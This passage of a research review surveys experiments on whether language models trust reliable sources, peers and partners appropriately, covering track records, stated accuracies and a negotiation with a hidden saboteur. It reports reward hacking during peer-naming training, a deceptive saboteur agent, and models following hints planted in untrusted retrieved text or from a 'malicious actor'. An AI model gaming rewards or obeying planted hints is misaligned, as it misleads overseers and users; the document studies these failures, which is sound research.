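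For lying scorekeepers, neither the round nor the letter changed accuracy by more than 3.5 points, and wording made almost no difference to the two larger models. Nik Khah concludes that detecting a lie is close to a fixed computation, whereas clearing an honest source is a judgment that irrelevant features can block. This may overstate the contrast, because a model that gives "lying" a high probability will still choose that letter if an irrelevant detail lowers the probability somewhat. The details could therefore be affecting both judgments but changing the answer in only one. Comparing the probabilities of the two letters would test this.

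Qwen 32B's results give some support to the simpler explanation that details shift the model's readiness to accuse. On the prose narrative, it cleared every honest scorekeeper but caught only 73% and 75% of the liars in the two lying situations. On the other three wordings, it caught every liar but cleared fewer of the honest scorekeepers. The bias towards accusation therefore varies with the wording, even within one model.

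The reminder that swaps and lies are equally common didn't help. If the models had only failed to account for swaps, the reminder should have helped them recognize more honest scorekeepers after a swap. Instead, accuracy in that situation fell by 8.6 points in Qwen 32B, stayed the same in Qwen 72B and rose by 2.7 points in Llama. Nik Khah had decided in advance that a gain below 5 points would suggest the models don't consider swaps at all. He now treats that interpretation as tentative, because the reminder also mentions lying and may have made the models focus on it.

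### Which results pass the registered rules

Before the main runs, Nik Khah wrote down rules for interpreting the results. He would treat a model as unable to read the task if it scored below 90% with the answer printed. He would void a model's run if it scored higher with the record alone than with the record and the printed answer, because the answer might be leaking. If a reversal raised accusations by more than 25 points without a record, he would compare the results with the flip rule instead of with chance. All three models exceeded the 25-point limit.

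He hadn't specified whether the first two rules apply to a model's average over the four situations or to each situation separately. He reports that he first chose the interpretation that made his results look better. Under that interpretation, all three large models pass.

If the rules apply to each situation, some results drop out:

- All of Qwen 32B's results stand.
- Qwen 72B loses the result for honest scorekeepers after a swap, because it scored 88.7% there with the answer printed. Its result without a swap stands, and it is enough to show the bias: 61.7% of honest scorekeepers cleared and every liar caught.
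- Llama loses both results for honest scorekeepers. After a swap, it scored only 74.2% with the answer printed. Without a swap, it did better with the record alone (74.2%) than with the record and the printed answer (70.7%). It also loses one result for liars, by a single prompt out of 256.

Applying the rule strictly may be too harsh on Llama's result without a swap. The rule exists to catch leaks, and there is no sign of one here. The result broke the rule because adding a record lowered a score that should have been nearly perfect, and that drop is itself a finding. Trouble reading can't fully explain Qwen 72B's result after a swap, because the model's score fell a further 47 points when it had to use the record instead of a printed answer.

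Nik Khah also registered a prediction of Qwen 72B's accuracy on honest scorekeepers after a swap. The model had scored 42.2% in a trial with 16 worlds, but he predicted 65% for the full run because other surprising results from small trials had shrunk or disappeared with more worlds. Its accuracy in the full run was 41.8%.

### From a verdict to a choice

The record line shows the true result next to the scorekeeper's report, so a model could answer the main question just by checking whether the two numbers match. For this reason, in the fresh-pair test, Nik Khah also used a separate prompt with the same history and record to ask which of the two new buttons pays.

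He then looked only at histories where the model had correctly called the scorekeeper a liar. In these, the Qwen models usually took the liar's report at face value. They chose the right new button, the one reported as worthless, between 12% and 20% of the time. Llama chose it between 37% and 44% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%.

The models are therefore too suspicious when asked about the scorekeeper and too trusting when asked about a button. Nik Khah warns that an agent might judge an honest source to be dishonest and then take its truthful reports to mean the opposite. He didn't observe this, and these models mostly fail to act on their judgments.

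He compares the result with the knowing-doing gap described by Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They found that models often fail to act on their own correct reasoning in bandit tasks, where an agent must find the best of several options by trying them. Training the models by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning narrowed the gap.

But "knowing" somewhat overstates what the model did in the scorekeeper case. It gave its verdict in a different prompt, so the conclusion that the scorekeeper lies was not in the text when it chose a button. It had to compare the record with the report, conclude that the scorekeeper lies, and reverse a different report before producing its one-letter answer.

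The versions with the answer printed suggest that the difficulty is combining these steps. The two prompts for a history are identical up to the question, so the model would learn from the printed line whether the scorekeeper lies, but not which new button to choose. With that line, the large models chose correctly 98.7–99.4% of the time. On this reading of the design, they can reverse a report when told that it comes from a liar. They rarely do so when they have to work that out from the record. An explicit statement is not always enough, though. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards an answer even when told that its source was right 0% of the time.

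Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar separation in newer models. In their fictional scenarios, two sources disagree about a fact, such as where an object is. One source was right in seven of its last eight reports, the other in four. The researchers asked each model which source had the better history and, in a separate prompt, which claim it supported. They then swapped the two histories and measured how much the choices changed.

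The formula for learning from a track record gives the two sources expected reliabilities of 8/10 and 5/10. The weaker source's report favours neither claim, and the stronger source's report makes its claim four times as likely as the alternative. A listener who picks the likelier claim should therefore switch claims whenever the histories are swapped, unless something else in the scenario favours one claim.

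Qwen3.8-27B named the better source 99.5% of the time, but its choices didn't change at all. GPT-5.4 named it every time, and its choices changed by 6 points. Claude Opus 4.7's choices changed by 33 points and Kimi-K2.6's by 88. Only GPT-6 Sol's changed by the full 100. On this task, some recent models still show a gap between recognising a good source and relying on it, while at least one shows no gap.

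When Zhang and colleagues also gave the models a trusted record of the disputed fact, most answered almost perfectly. This test is easier than the fresh pair because the record contains the answer, so the model doesn't have to judge either source.

### Written reasoning and newer models

Nik Khah's results come from a single-author preprint that tested models released in 2024 on one set of 64 worlds and its repaired copy. Nobody appears to have published a replication, or a rerun with models that reason in writing before they answer. He acknowledges that such reasoning might help models clear honest sources of suspicion. He defends the one-letter format by arguing that an agent choosing its next action makes a single-step judgment, but many current agents write out their reasoning first.

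The format also tests how well models perform without written reasoning, which has improved relatively slowly. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning, and finds that models' abilities without it have grown about half as fast as a well-known measure of their abilities with it. A newer model might therefore do much better at the scorekeeper game with written reasoning, but only modestly better without it.

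How much reasoning would help probably depends on the question. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tests the idea that written steps help when a task needs more consecutive steps than a model can perform internally, and add little when it needs few. Its results on mathematics support the first part of that idea. Recognizing that an honest scorekeeper is honest takes one comparison, while choosing the right new button takes a comparison, a conclusion and a reversal. If the idea is right, written reasoning should help more with choosing the button than with judging the scorekeeper honest.

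Indirect evidence suggests that reasoning brings a model's actions closer to its beliefs. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze. They estimated its beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The gap between the move it made and the best move given those beliefs and values fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after. The estimated beliefs became less precise, so the improvement didn't come from the model locating itself better. However, the maze contains no unreliable source, and the estimates depend on how well the researchers could read the model's internal activity.

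Zhang and colleagues' comparison between models can't isolate the effect of reasoning either. They ran the Qwen models with reasoning switched off and the commercial models on their providers' own settings, so GPT-6 Sol's perfect score could be due to the model, the settings or both.

Changing the prompt can make a large difference. When the prompt restated the relevant facts at the end, swapping the histories changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 26 points instead of 1. Organising the same facts by source added nothing, but a general rule for weighing evidence raised the figure to 64. With the same prompt changes, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's choices still changed by less than 1 point.

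## Experiments that vary a partner's track record

A verified record shows what happened on one occasion, but an agent that works with the same partners for a while can also use their track records. Several experiments from 2026 vary these records, or what a partner does next, to test whether language models trust reliable partners. Small models trained only to answer correctly made little use of the records. Larger models can often name the reliable partner, but even then they don't always choose well.

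### Exchanging the roles of two peers

Zhou and colleagues gave a model two peers, agents that answer the same questions as the model. In five earlier rounds, one peer was always right and the other always wrong. The model then saw both peers' answers to a new question before giving its own. Normally the peer with the perfect record was right again, but in the identity-flip test it was wrong and the other peer was right. A model that relies on the history should fail this test, whereas one that judges only the current answers should do as well as usual.

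Zhou and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The questions were mathematics problems from Math500 and programming problems from LiveCode. In one version the peers showed their reasoning on the new question, and in the other they gave only their answers. In a further test, both peers were wrong. The table also gives each model's accuracy when trained and tested without peers.

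| Questions and model | Peers show | No peers | Usual roles | Roles exchanged | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500, Qwen | answers | 64.9% | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Math500, Qwen | reasoning | 64.9% | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Math500, Llama | answers | 37.8% | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Math500, Llama | reasoning | 37.8% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| LiveCode, Qwen | answers | 63.5% | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
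| LiveCode, Qwen | reasoning | 63.5% | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| LiveCode, Llama | answers | 43.2% | 59.5% | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| LiveCode, Llama | reasoning | 43.2% | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

Swapping the roles changed accuracy only slightly and sometimes raised it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models learned very little from the history about how trustworthy the peers were, and relied on superficial cues in the current round.

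The differences between the two arrangements are even less certain than they look. Zhou and colleagues don't state the size of these test sets, but the percentages fit about 37 mathematics problems and 74 programming problems. Qwen's drops on Math500 would then be two questions with reasoning and four with answers only. Even if four answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, a split that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight.

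The totals across rows are steadier than the individual rows. With reasoning visible, the gains and losses cancel exactly. With answers only, the models lost a net 13 of 222 answers, about 6 percentage points. A model that followed the history alone would have lost nearly all 222, so the history had at most a small influence.

### What the flip test can and cannot show

The models didn't necessarily rely on superficial cues. When a peer shows its reasoning, a model can check it regardless of the peer's record. A model that found the mistake in one derivation and none in the other would be right to disregard both records, and its accuracy wouldn't change when the peers switched roles. A stable score when peers show their reasoning is therefore consistent with both good judgment and being swayed by a confident explanation.

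Qwen solved 64.9% of the mathematics problems without peers and 48.7% after reading two peers' flawed derivations. This suggests that the derivations misled it to some extent, but that it didn't simply adopt whatever it read.

The answer-only version is the cleaner test of trust in a partner's track record, because it gives the model no explanation to check or be impressed by. The model can still try to solve the problem itself, and Qwen apparently did so to some extent. It scored 73.0% and 62.2% in the two arrangements, while choosing between the two answers at random would give 50% in either. Llama scored about at chance on the same problems, with 43.2% and 51.4%.

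When both bare answers were wrong, Qwen's accuracy fell to 5.4%. Zhou and colleagues call this blind conformity, but the training suggests a milder explanation. On every training question, one of the two peers was right, so a model could safely learn to choose between their answers and never produce a third. The peer who was right also had the better record, so the models didn't need the history. Judging the current answers earned the same reward as judging the peers.

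How much should the history have counted? Suppose the model knows that one peer was right five times out of five and the other never. By the formula for learning from a track record, their expected reliabilities are 6/7 and 1/7. If they now disagree and one of them is right, the odds in favour of the first are

(6/7 × 6/7) : (1/7 × 1/7) = 36 : 1

Only very strong evidence about the problem itself should outweigh that. A model that had the records and used them properly would have scored far below 62.2% after the exchange, unless its confidence in its own solution was nearly always very high.

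The history listed the earlier questions and each peer's answers without the correct answers. It showed that the peers had disagreed five times, but a model had to solve the old problems itself to work out who had been right.

In principle, Qwen could have identified the reliable peer by solving the old problems itself. If it solved 65% of them and guessed between the two answers on the rest, it would side with the right peer in about 82% of rounds, and the majority of five rounds would identify the reliable peer about 96% of the time. But this is a lot of extra work for a small model that also has a new problem to solve, and it brought no extra reward during training. The flip test therefore shows that these models didn't use the history, but not that they would ignore a record that already marked each answer as right or wrong.

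### Judging the peers before seeing the question

Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy, *Epistemic Context Learning*, that forces the model to judge its peers by their history. In the first stage, the model sees only that history and writes a profile of each peer, so the peers' new answers cannot influence the profiles. In the second, it sees the profiles, the new question and the new answers, but no longer the history.

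Splitting the task helped even without training, raising Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 50.0% to 75.7% on the programming problems with bare answers. When Zhou and colleagues trained the two-stage version with a reward only for correct final answers, it did little better than the trained one-stage version, at 77.0% against 75.7%. Adding a reward for naming the reliable peer at the end of the first stage raised accuracy to 89.2%. On Math500, the trained one-stage version scored 73.0%, and the trained two-stage version scored 75.7% without the naming reward and 81.1% with it.

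Adding the naming reward to the one-stage version lowered accuracy with bare answers from 73.0% to 62.2% on Math500 and from 75.7% to 55.4% on LiveCode. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The reliable peer was also right about the new question, so a model could try to name it by looking at the new answers. Rewarding correct verdicts about sources can therefore teach a model to use a cue that is available when it gives the verdict.

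Zhou and colleagues tested larger models in a harder setting with four peers, one of whom was always right. A single model wrote all four peers' arguments and was told to defend each assigned answer confidently, whether right or wrong, so the tested models couldn't identify the reliable peer by its confidence. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

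On MMLU-Pro, most models named the reliable peer more than 90% of the time, and the lowest rate was 82.2%. On GPQA, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash did so 85–92.5% of the time. The small Qwen 3-4B and 8B reached only 40–52.5% even after training, compared with 25% for choosing at random.

The models rank in the same order on naming the reliable peer as on answering the GPQA questions without peers. On their own, Gemini 3 Flash answered 90.0% correctly, GPT-5-mini 82.5%, DeepSeek 77.5% and the two Qwen models 55.0% and 52.5%. This makes sense, since a model without the correct answers can only compare the peers' past answers with its own. It would rate a peer highly for sharing its mistakes, and the history helps it least in the subjects where it most needs help.

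The flip test now gave a very different result. When the trusted peer was wrong about the new question, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro with bare answers fell from 97.8% to 66.7% when it named one peer, and from 96.7% to 46.7% when it wrote free-form profiles. Qwen 3-4B fell from 82.2% to 63.3% in the naming version, so the profiles clearly influenced both models' answers. GPT-5-mini fell less, from 87.8% to 78.9%, perhaps because it relied more on its own view of the question.

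This kind of trust can make a model less accurate when its peers are wrong. On GPQA questions that all four peers got wrong, Gemini 3 Flash answered 72.5% correctly when it had no history, but only 35.0% when it had first named a peer to trust. Also giving it its own independent answer raised this to 55.0%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a peer with a good record may later fail or become compromised, and that their method doesn't solve this problem.

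Naming the reliable peer also didn't always lead to the right answer. On GPQA with bare answers, Qwen 3-4B named it for 21 of the 40 questions. Copying that peer would have made all 21 answers correct, but the model got only 14 right. GPT-5-mini named the right peer for 36 questions and answered 31 of them correctly. The percentages are rough with so few questions, but both models clearly sometimes identified the best source and then answered differently.

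### Keeping the record outside the model

A system with access to the correct answers doesn't need a language model to mark the history. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, keep a separate score for each peer and update it after every question. The full method uses a matrix so that a peer can have different scores for different kinds of question. For a single kind of question, it reduces to a number m, which changes to

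γ·m + η·c

where c is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, η sets the size of each step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes old evidence fade.

Fading lets the score follow a peer whose reliability changes. After a long run of right answers, m settles near η/(1 − γ). After n wrong answers in a row, it is η(2γⁿ − 1)/(1 − γ), which is negative once γⁿ is below one half. With γ = 0.9 this takes seven errors, however long the perfect record was. Under the formula for an unchanging source, a peer with 100 right answers would have to make 100 errors before its expected reliability fell to one half. The disadvantage of fading is that a long record can't make the score much more certain than a moderately long one.

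In a test where the reliable peer changed, adding this memory raised how often the very small Qwen3-0.6B picked the right peer from 46.2% to 71.1%. On unfamiliar kinds of tasks, choosing a peer from the scores alone gave better answers overall than majority voting or always using the best single peer. The scores come from marked answers and simple arithmetic, so the result provides little evidence about the judgment of language models, but it does show that track records contain usable information that small models fail to extract on their own.

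A model that finds a better partner must still make use of what the partner says. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain in Answer Accuracy* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six agents that each hold one text passage. Two passages contain evidence for the question and four are distractions, and the agents don't know who has which. An algorithm chooses whose answer each agent reads, and learns from whether the agent's revised answer improves. After 40 questions, the researchers either kept what the algorithm had learned or reset it, then ran another 40.

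Keeping the memory led agents to consult another holder of evidence more often, by 4.9 percentage points with Qwen3-32B and 4.1 with Gemma-4-31B. Their final answers didn't measurably improve: on a 100-point scale of word overlap with the correct answer, the changes were −1.3 and +0.2, and both confidence intervals included zero. This doesn't rule out a benefit from better consultation, because changing about one choice in twenty could hardly have a large effect.

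Chu and colleagues also ran a version of the role exchange with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. They gave the evidence to agents that had previously held distractions, so the memory now pointed to the wrong partners. The effect of keeping the memory was 1.4 points worse than in runs where the roles stayed the same, again with an interval that included zero. The experiment detected no benefit from a good record and no harm from an outdated one.

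### Responding to evidence and choosing well

To measure how well a model acts on a track record, an experimenter has to know the best action. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 324 scenarios in which the best action can be calculated. Each scenario describes a partner and gives its probability of success in different circumstances, along with the cost of each available action. The model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the partner's work or pay for a safer alternative. The best action is the one with the lowest expected cost over all the remaining decisions.

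In one scenario, the model has to get three jobs done, of types X, Y and X. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that never fails. The partner is either good (90% success rate) or weak (30%) at each type of job. It starts with a 70% chance of being good at X and a separate 70% chance of being good at Y. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change makes the partner good or weak at X at random.

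Suppose the partner succeeds at the first job. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was good at X is

(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875

Allowing for the software change lowers this to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725. The partner's chance of success at the last job is then 0.9 × 0.725 + 0.3 × 0.275 = 0.735. A failure there costs 12, so delegating costs 3.18 on average, less than the backup's 3.50. If the partner had failed at the first job, delegating the last one would cost 5.88 on average, and the backup would be better.

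Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of such histories to test separately whether a model responds to evidence and whether it chooses well. The two histories in a pair contain the same earlier actions but different evidence, and the model makes one decision for each in separate conversations. The best action differs between the histories in 31 pairs and is the same in the other five. One of these five uses the scenario above and varies only whether the partner succeeded at the Y job. Since that result has no bearing on X, the model should delegate the last job either way.

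| Model | Switched or held as expected | Best action in both histories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 of 36 | 29 of 36 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 32 of 36 | 29 of 36 |

Claude Sonnet 5 changed or kept its choice as expected in every pair, but it chose the best action in both histories in only 31 pairs (86.1%). In one pair it got wrong, a partner has done one job under a default contract, and the model chooses the terms for two more. If the first job failed a quality check, the best choice is a performance contract, which costs more but can encourage extra effort. If the job passed, the default contract is best. Sonnet chose the performance contract after the pass and an even more protective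 guaranteed contract after the failure. It correctly chose more protection after the failure than after the pass, but it chose too much in both cases. Gemini made the same two choices, and this was the only pair it got wrong.

The contract error resembles the bias towards accusation in the scorekeeper game. A test that checks only whether trust rises and falls with the evidence would miss it. The models rarely made the opposite mistake of reacting to evidence that has no bearing on the decision. Five models got all five stable pairs right, and the other two missed one each. But five pairs are too few to establish much, and each model answered every prompt only once.

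A model might buy too much protection because its estimate of the partner is too pessimistic, or because it misjudges what the protection is worth. To help distinguish these explanations, Chu and Huang reran 24 scenarios, including some about contracts, and supplied the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states at every step. If wrong estimates were the whole problem, this should have removed the errors. In comparable decisions, GPT-6 Luna corrected four errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six but made five new ones. At least for these two models, much of the difficulty is therefore in turning a correct estimate into a decision.

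The full scenarios also show when models pay for a test to learn more about a partner. In 32 scenarios, the test was a waste of money. Sonnet paid in 29 of them and Gemini in 26, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The seven models bought 108 such tests, and 61 of these could not have reduced later costs even if they had been free, because the result would have changed the model's estimate of the partner without leading to a better decision. Frequent testing alone doesn't show vigilance, because a model that checks everything hasn't learned which partners it needs to check.

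The same models can overlook evidence that comes from ordinary work. In one scenario, two advisers propose different routes. Reserving both has a slightly lower initial expected cost than relying on one adviser (1.837 against 1.860), but it shows only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the total expected cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Across 15 scenarios with this structure, Sol made the better first choice every time, Sonnet once and Haiku never. When seven of these scenarios offered similar information as an explicit audit, Sonnet bought the audit every time it should have.

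At least one recent model, Sol, can handle the whole task, from evidence to belief to action. It chose the best action at all three stages in 96.9% of the 324 scenarios, compared with 62.3% for Sonnet and 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B. But the prompts state the partner's possible success rates and all the costs, so the task is closer to a probability exercise than to judging an unfamiliar source. The scenarios also don't include partners whose style or name is misleading about their track record, so they don't test which a model would follow.

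### Recognising a saboteur without reaching agreement

Most partners in these experiments are fallible rather than deceptive, but *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies one that hides its purpose. Five agents negotiate the terms of a project, such as its budget and location, and a deal needs four votes. Each agent has private preferences and a minimum it should accept. One agent pretends to have ordinary interests, but its secret goal is for the talks to fail.

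The same five agents play 20 games. After each game, they give each other trust scores between 0 and 1, and they carry only these scores into the next game. Identifying the saboteur isn't trivial, because one or two of the honest agents are hard bargainers, who also reject acceptable offers in the hope of better ones. Each game has a deal that satisfies every honest agent, and the honest agents have enough votes to pass it.

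Sarker and colleagues focused on two models with reasoning switched on, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast. They compared three ways to produce the scores: a fixed statistical formula applied to the good and bad behaviour the model reports, a set of five measures of obstruction, and the model's own criteria. In the setting with two hard bargainers, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5–100% of assessments by the fifth game.

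These high rates don't establish that the agents recognised dishonesty. An agent for which no deal is acceptable also tends to obstruct deals, and obstruction is visible whatever its motive. With the five measures of obstruction, Gemini ranked an honest agent below the saboteur in about 10% of comparisons. Most of its low-trust votes under that method were on proposals from honest agents that bargained hard. When the models chose their own criteria, they reported giving the most weight to compromise and to consistency with stated priorities. These criteria are closer to a test of honesty, although the reported weights may not match what determined the scores.

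Accurate trust scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. In the setting with one hard bargainer, Grok agents reached agreement in 45.5% of games without scores and in 35.5–45.0% with them, depending on the scoring method. When the prompt also explained how to use the scores in making proposals and voting, agreement rose to 58.0–68.5%.

To test whether the advice helped even without accurate scores, Sarker and colleagues gave other agents the same advice with every score fixed at 0.5, or with random scores. Neither version significantly increased agreement. They also gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided ones had produced. In the setting with one hard bargainer, this raised agreement by 16.5–30.5 points over the unguided agents. The unguided agents therefore already had useful information about their partners but didn't use it well.

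The effect did not hold in every case. With two hard bargainers, the same replay raised Grok's agreement by only 3.5–8.0 points, which could be due to chance. Gemini identified the saboteur well with its own criteria, but the advice did not significantly change how often its agents reached a deal.

In every condition, the unguided agents accepted good offers more often from proposers they trusted, whereas the Qwen models in the fresh-pair test rarely acted on their verdicts. The negotiators' difficulty was more strategic. With two hard bargainers, about 90% of the failed Gemini games with trust scores included an honest proposal that every honest agent could have accepted, but that the saboteur and one hard bargainer rejected. The figure for Grok was up to 48%. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, so it could have predicted the saboteur's rejection. Since two rejections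 block a deal, its own vote would decide the outcome, but it recognised this in its written reasoning in only 0.8% of cases.

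## Telling a model how often a source is right

The previous experiments didn't state how reliable the peers and negotiators were, so a model had to estimate this from their behaviour. If the prompt gives the source's accuracy, the model only has to weight the claim accordingly, and the experimenter can compare its response with an exact benchmark. The small models tested this way moved towards a claim even when the prompt described its source as always wrong. Most of the larger models responded to the stated accuracy, but to very different degrees.

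### The right weight with several options

Most of these experiments use multiple-choice questions, so the yes/no formula needs extending. Suppose a question has K options and a source names the correct one with probability r. When the source is wrong, it picks each of the K − 1 wrong options equally often. It now names option X.

If X is correct, the source names it with probability r. If another option is correct, the source can name X only by making an error, and one error in K − 1 falls on X, so the probability is (1 − r)/(K − 1). The first probability divided by the second is the factor by which the report multiplies the odds of X. Its logarithm is the log-odds shift:

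ln(r(K − 1)/(1 − r))

With two options, this is the yes/no formula again. With four options, it gives:

- for r = 0.9, ln(0.9 × 3/0.1) = ln 27 = +3.30
- for r = 0.25, ln(0.25 × 3/0.75) = ln 1 = 0
- for r = 0.1, ln(0.1 × 3/0.9) = ln(1/3) = −1.10

A listener who gave X a probability of 50% before the report should therefore move to 96%, stay at 50% or drop to 25%.

On a question with K options, a source's report carries no information when the source is right 1/K of the time. A source that is right on half of four-option questions is therefore still informative, with a log-odds shift of +1.10. A source that is right 20% of the time is slightly worse than chance with four options, at chance with five, and better than chance with ten.

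The formula also depends on errors being spread evenly across the wrong options. If a source usually picks the most tempting wrong option when it errs, its report is weaker evidence when it names that option and stronger evidence when it names a different one.

### Hints from a professor, a friend and a dog

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* measured these shifts in small versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and SmolLM3 (2 to 4 billion parameters). For each model, the researchers took 800 four-option exam questions from MMLU, picked one option per question whether or not it was correct, and added a sentence saying that a professor, "my friend" or "my dog" thinks this option is the answer. The models reasoned in writing before answering. Qwen and Gemma answered each version of a question 500 times and SmolLM3 200 times, so the researchers could estimate the probability of every answer with and without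 the hint.

The professor's hint raised the log-odds of the suggested option by 3.86 on average in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. The dog's hint raised them by 2.40 and 2.08, and the friend's had almost the same effect as the dog's. Solving the formula for r shows what reliability would justify a shift of size s:

r = eˢ/(eˢ + K − 1)

Qwen responded to the professor as if he were right 94% of the time, and to the dog as if it were right 79% of the time. For Gemma, the figures were 91% and 73%.

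These responses resemble the correct use of evidence in form. Under Bayes' rule, a report shifts the log-odds of the option it suggests by the same amount whatever the listener believed before, and it leaves the relative probabilities of the other options unchanged. All three models roughly followed both patterns. The average shift stayed fairly level across options that a model chose between 10% and 90% of the time without a hint. Most of the change in the answers consisted of the suggested option becoming more likely while the others stayed in proportion to one another.

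The shift should depend only on the source, but it also varied widely between questions. Where the dog's hint had a strong effect, the friend's usually did too, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The researchers could predict one source's effect on a question from the effects of the other two. A listener may have good reason to trust a professor more on some subjects than on others, but that hardly explains why the effect of the dog's hints varied in the same way.

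The researchers suggest that training could produce this pattern if it rewards models for following hints. In a simulation, they first taught a tiny model that one source was informative and another was not, then rewarded it equally for following either. The uninformative source gained substantial influence, though less than the informative one had. This shows only that the explanation is possible. The researchers had no training records for the three real models, and they chose which point in the simulated training to analyse because the curves there looked like the real ones.

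### Figures that should count against a claim

For Qwen and Gemma, the researchers replaced the professor with an "independent predictor" and stated how often it is right. The prompt also said that its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, so the formula applies exactly. On 200 questions per model, the average shifts were:

| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Gemma's shift | Qwen's shift |
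|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 1% | −3.50 | +1.68 | +2.83 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |
| 99% | +5.69 | +1.95 | +4.31 |
| 100% | +∞ | +2.10 | +4.41 |

Qwen's shift is almost exactly right at 95%, but at 5%, where the shift should be negative, Qwen still moved 2.53 towards the suggested option. Testing it only with a very accurate source would therefore make it look as if it weighs stated accuracy well. From 5% to 95%, the correct shift grows by 5.89, Qwen's by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Gemma responded to all nine stated accuracies as if the predictor were right between 60% and 73% of the time.

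The top and bottom rows can't match the benchmark exactly, because a finite number of answers can't produce an infinite shift. The benchmark also assumes that the model accepts the description. A listener might wonder why anybody would mention a predictor that is never right, and so doubt the figure. Such doubts could explain a weak response to the number, but they hardly explain why Qwen chose the suggested option more often after reading that the predictor is always wrong (79% of the time) than it did without the prediction (49%).

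Both models can lower the probability they give to an option that the prompt mentions. When the prompt said the professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The positive shifts are therefore not just a pull towards whichever letter appears in the prompt. By the formula, a fall of 3.1 is the right response to a predictor that names X and is right about 1.5% of the time. Qwen made that adjustment when the sentence contained the word "not", but when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 1%, the log-odds of X rose by almost as much.

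A negated claim is explicitly against X, but when the prompt gives a claim for X and a below-chance accuracy figure, the model has to infer that the claim is evidence against X. Nik Khah's larger models could reverse a liar's report when the prompt stated the lie, but rarely when they had to infer it. The small models here failed even though the prompt gave them all the information they needed to draw the conclusion.

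Describing the source's motive worked better than giving a number, but not well enough. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift fell to +0.44 in both models. The correct shift is less clear here, because a malicious source may be ignorant, or may name the right answer in the hope that a suspicious listener will reject it. But a hint from a competent saboteur who always names a wrong option should lower the odds of X, and it is hard to see why any saboteur's hint should raise them.

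The average also hides opposite reactions. On some questions the models reasoned that the suggestion was a lie and chose something else, while on others they took it for an order. In one published example, Gemma wrote that it had to "adhere to the instruction" and pick the letter the malicious actor had suggested. Better estimates of reliability wouldn't fix that error, because the model misunderstood what the suggestion was for.

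The researchers also put the professor's and the dog's hints into a passage that looked like a retrieved web page. Some prompts warned that the passage was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. The shifts would have been zero if the models had followed this warning, but it only roughly halved them. With the warning, the professor's hint still shifted Qwen by 1.71 and Gemma by 2.06.

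All of these results come from very small models. Estimating shifts takes hundreds of answers per question, which the researchers say would cost too much with much larger models.

### How larger models respond to the figure

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested four larger models with a method that needs only one answer per prompt. They took 5,000 questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu from MMLU-Pro and its Indian-language counterpart. For each question they fixed one wrong option and added a sentence such as "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option X". The models had to reply with a single letter, without written reasoning. Ravikiran and Vohra then counted how often each model switched to X on questions it had answered correctly without the sentence. The last column gives the result when the prompt attributed the same wrong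 option to "a subject expert" and stated no accuracy.

| Model | 20% accurate | 50% accurate | 90% accurate | Subject expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

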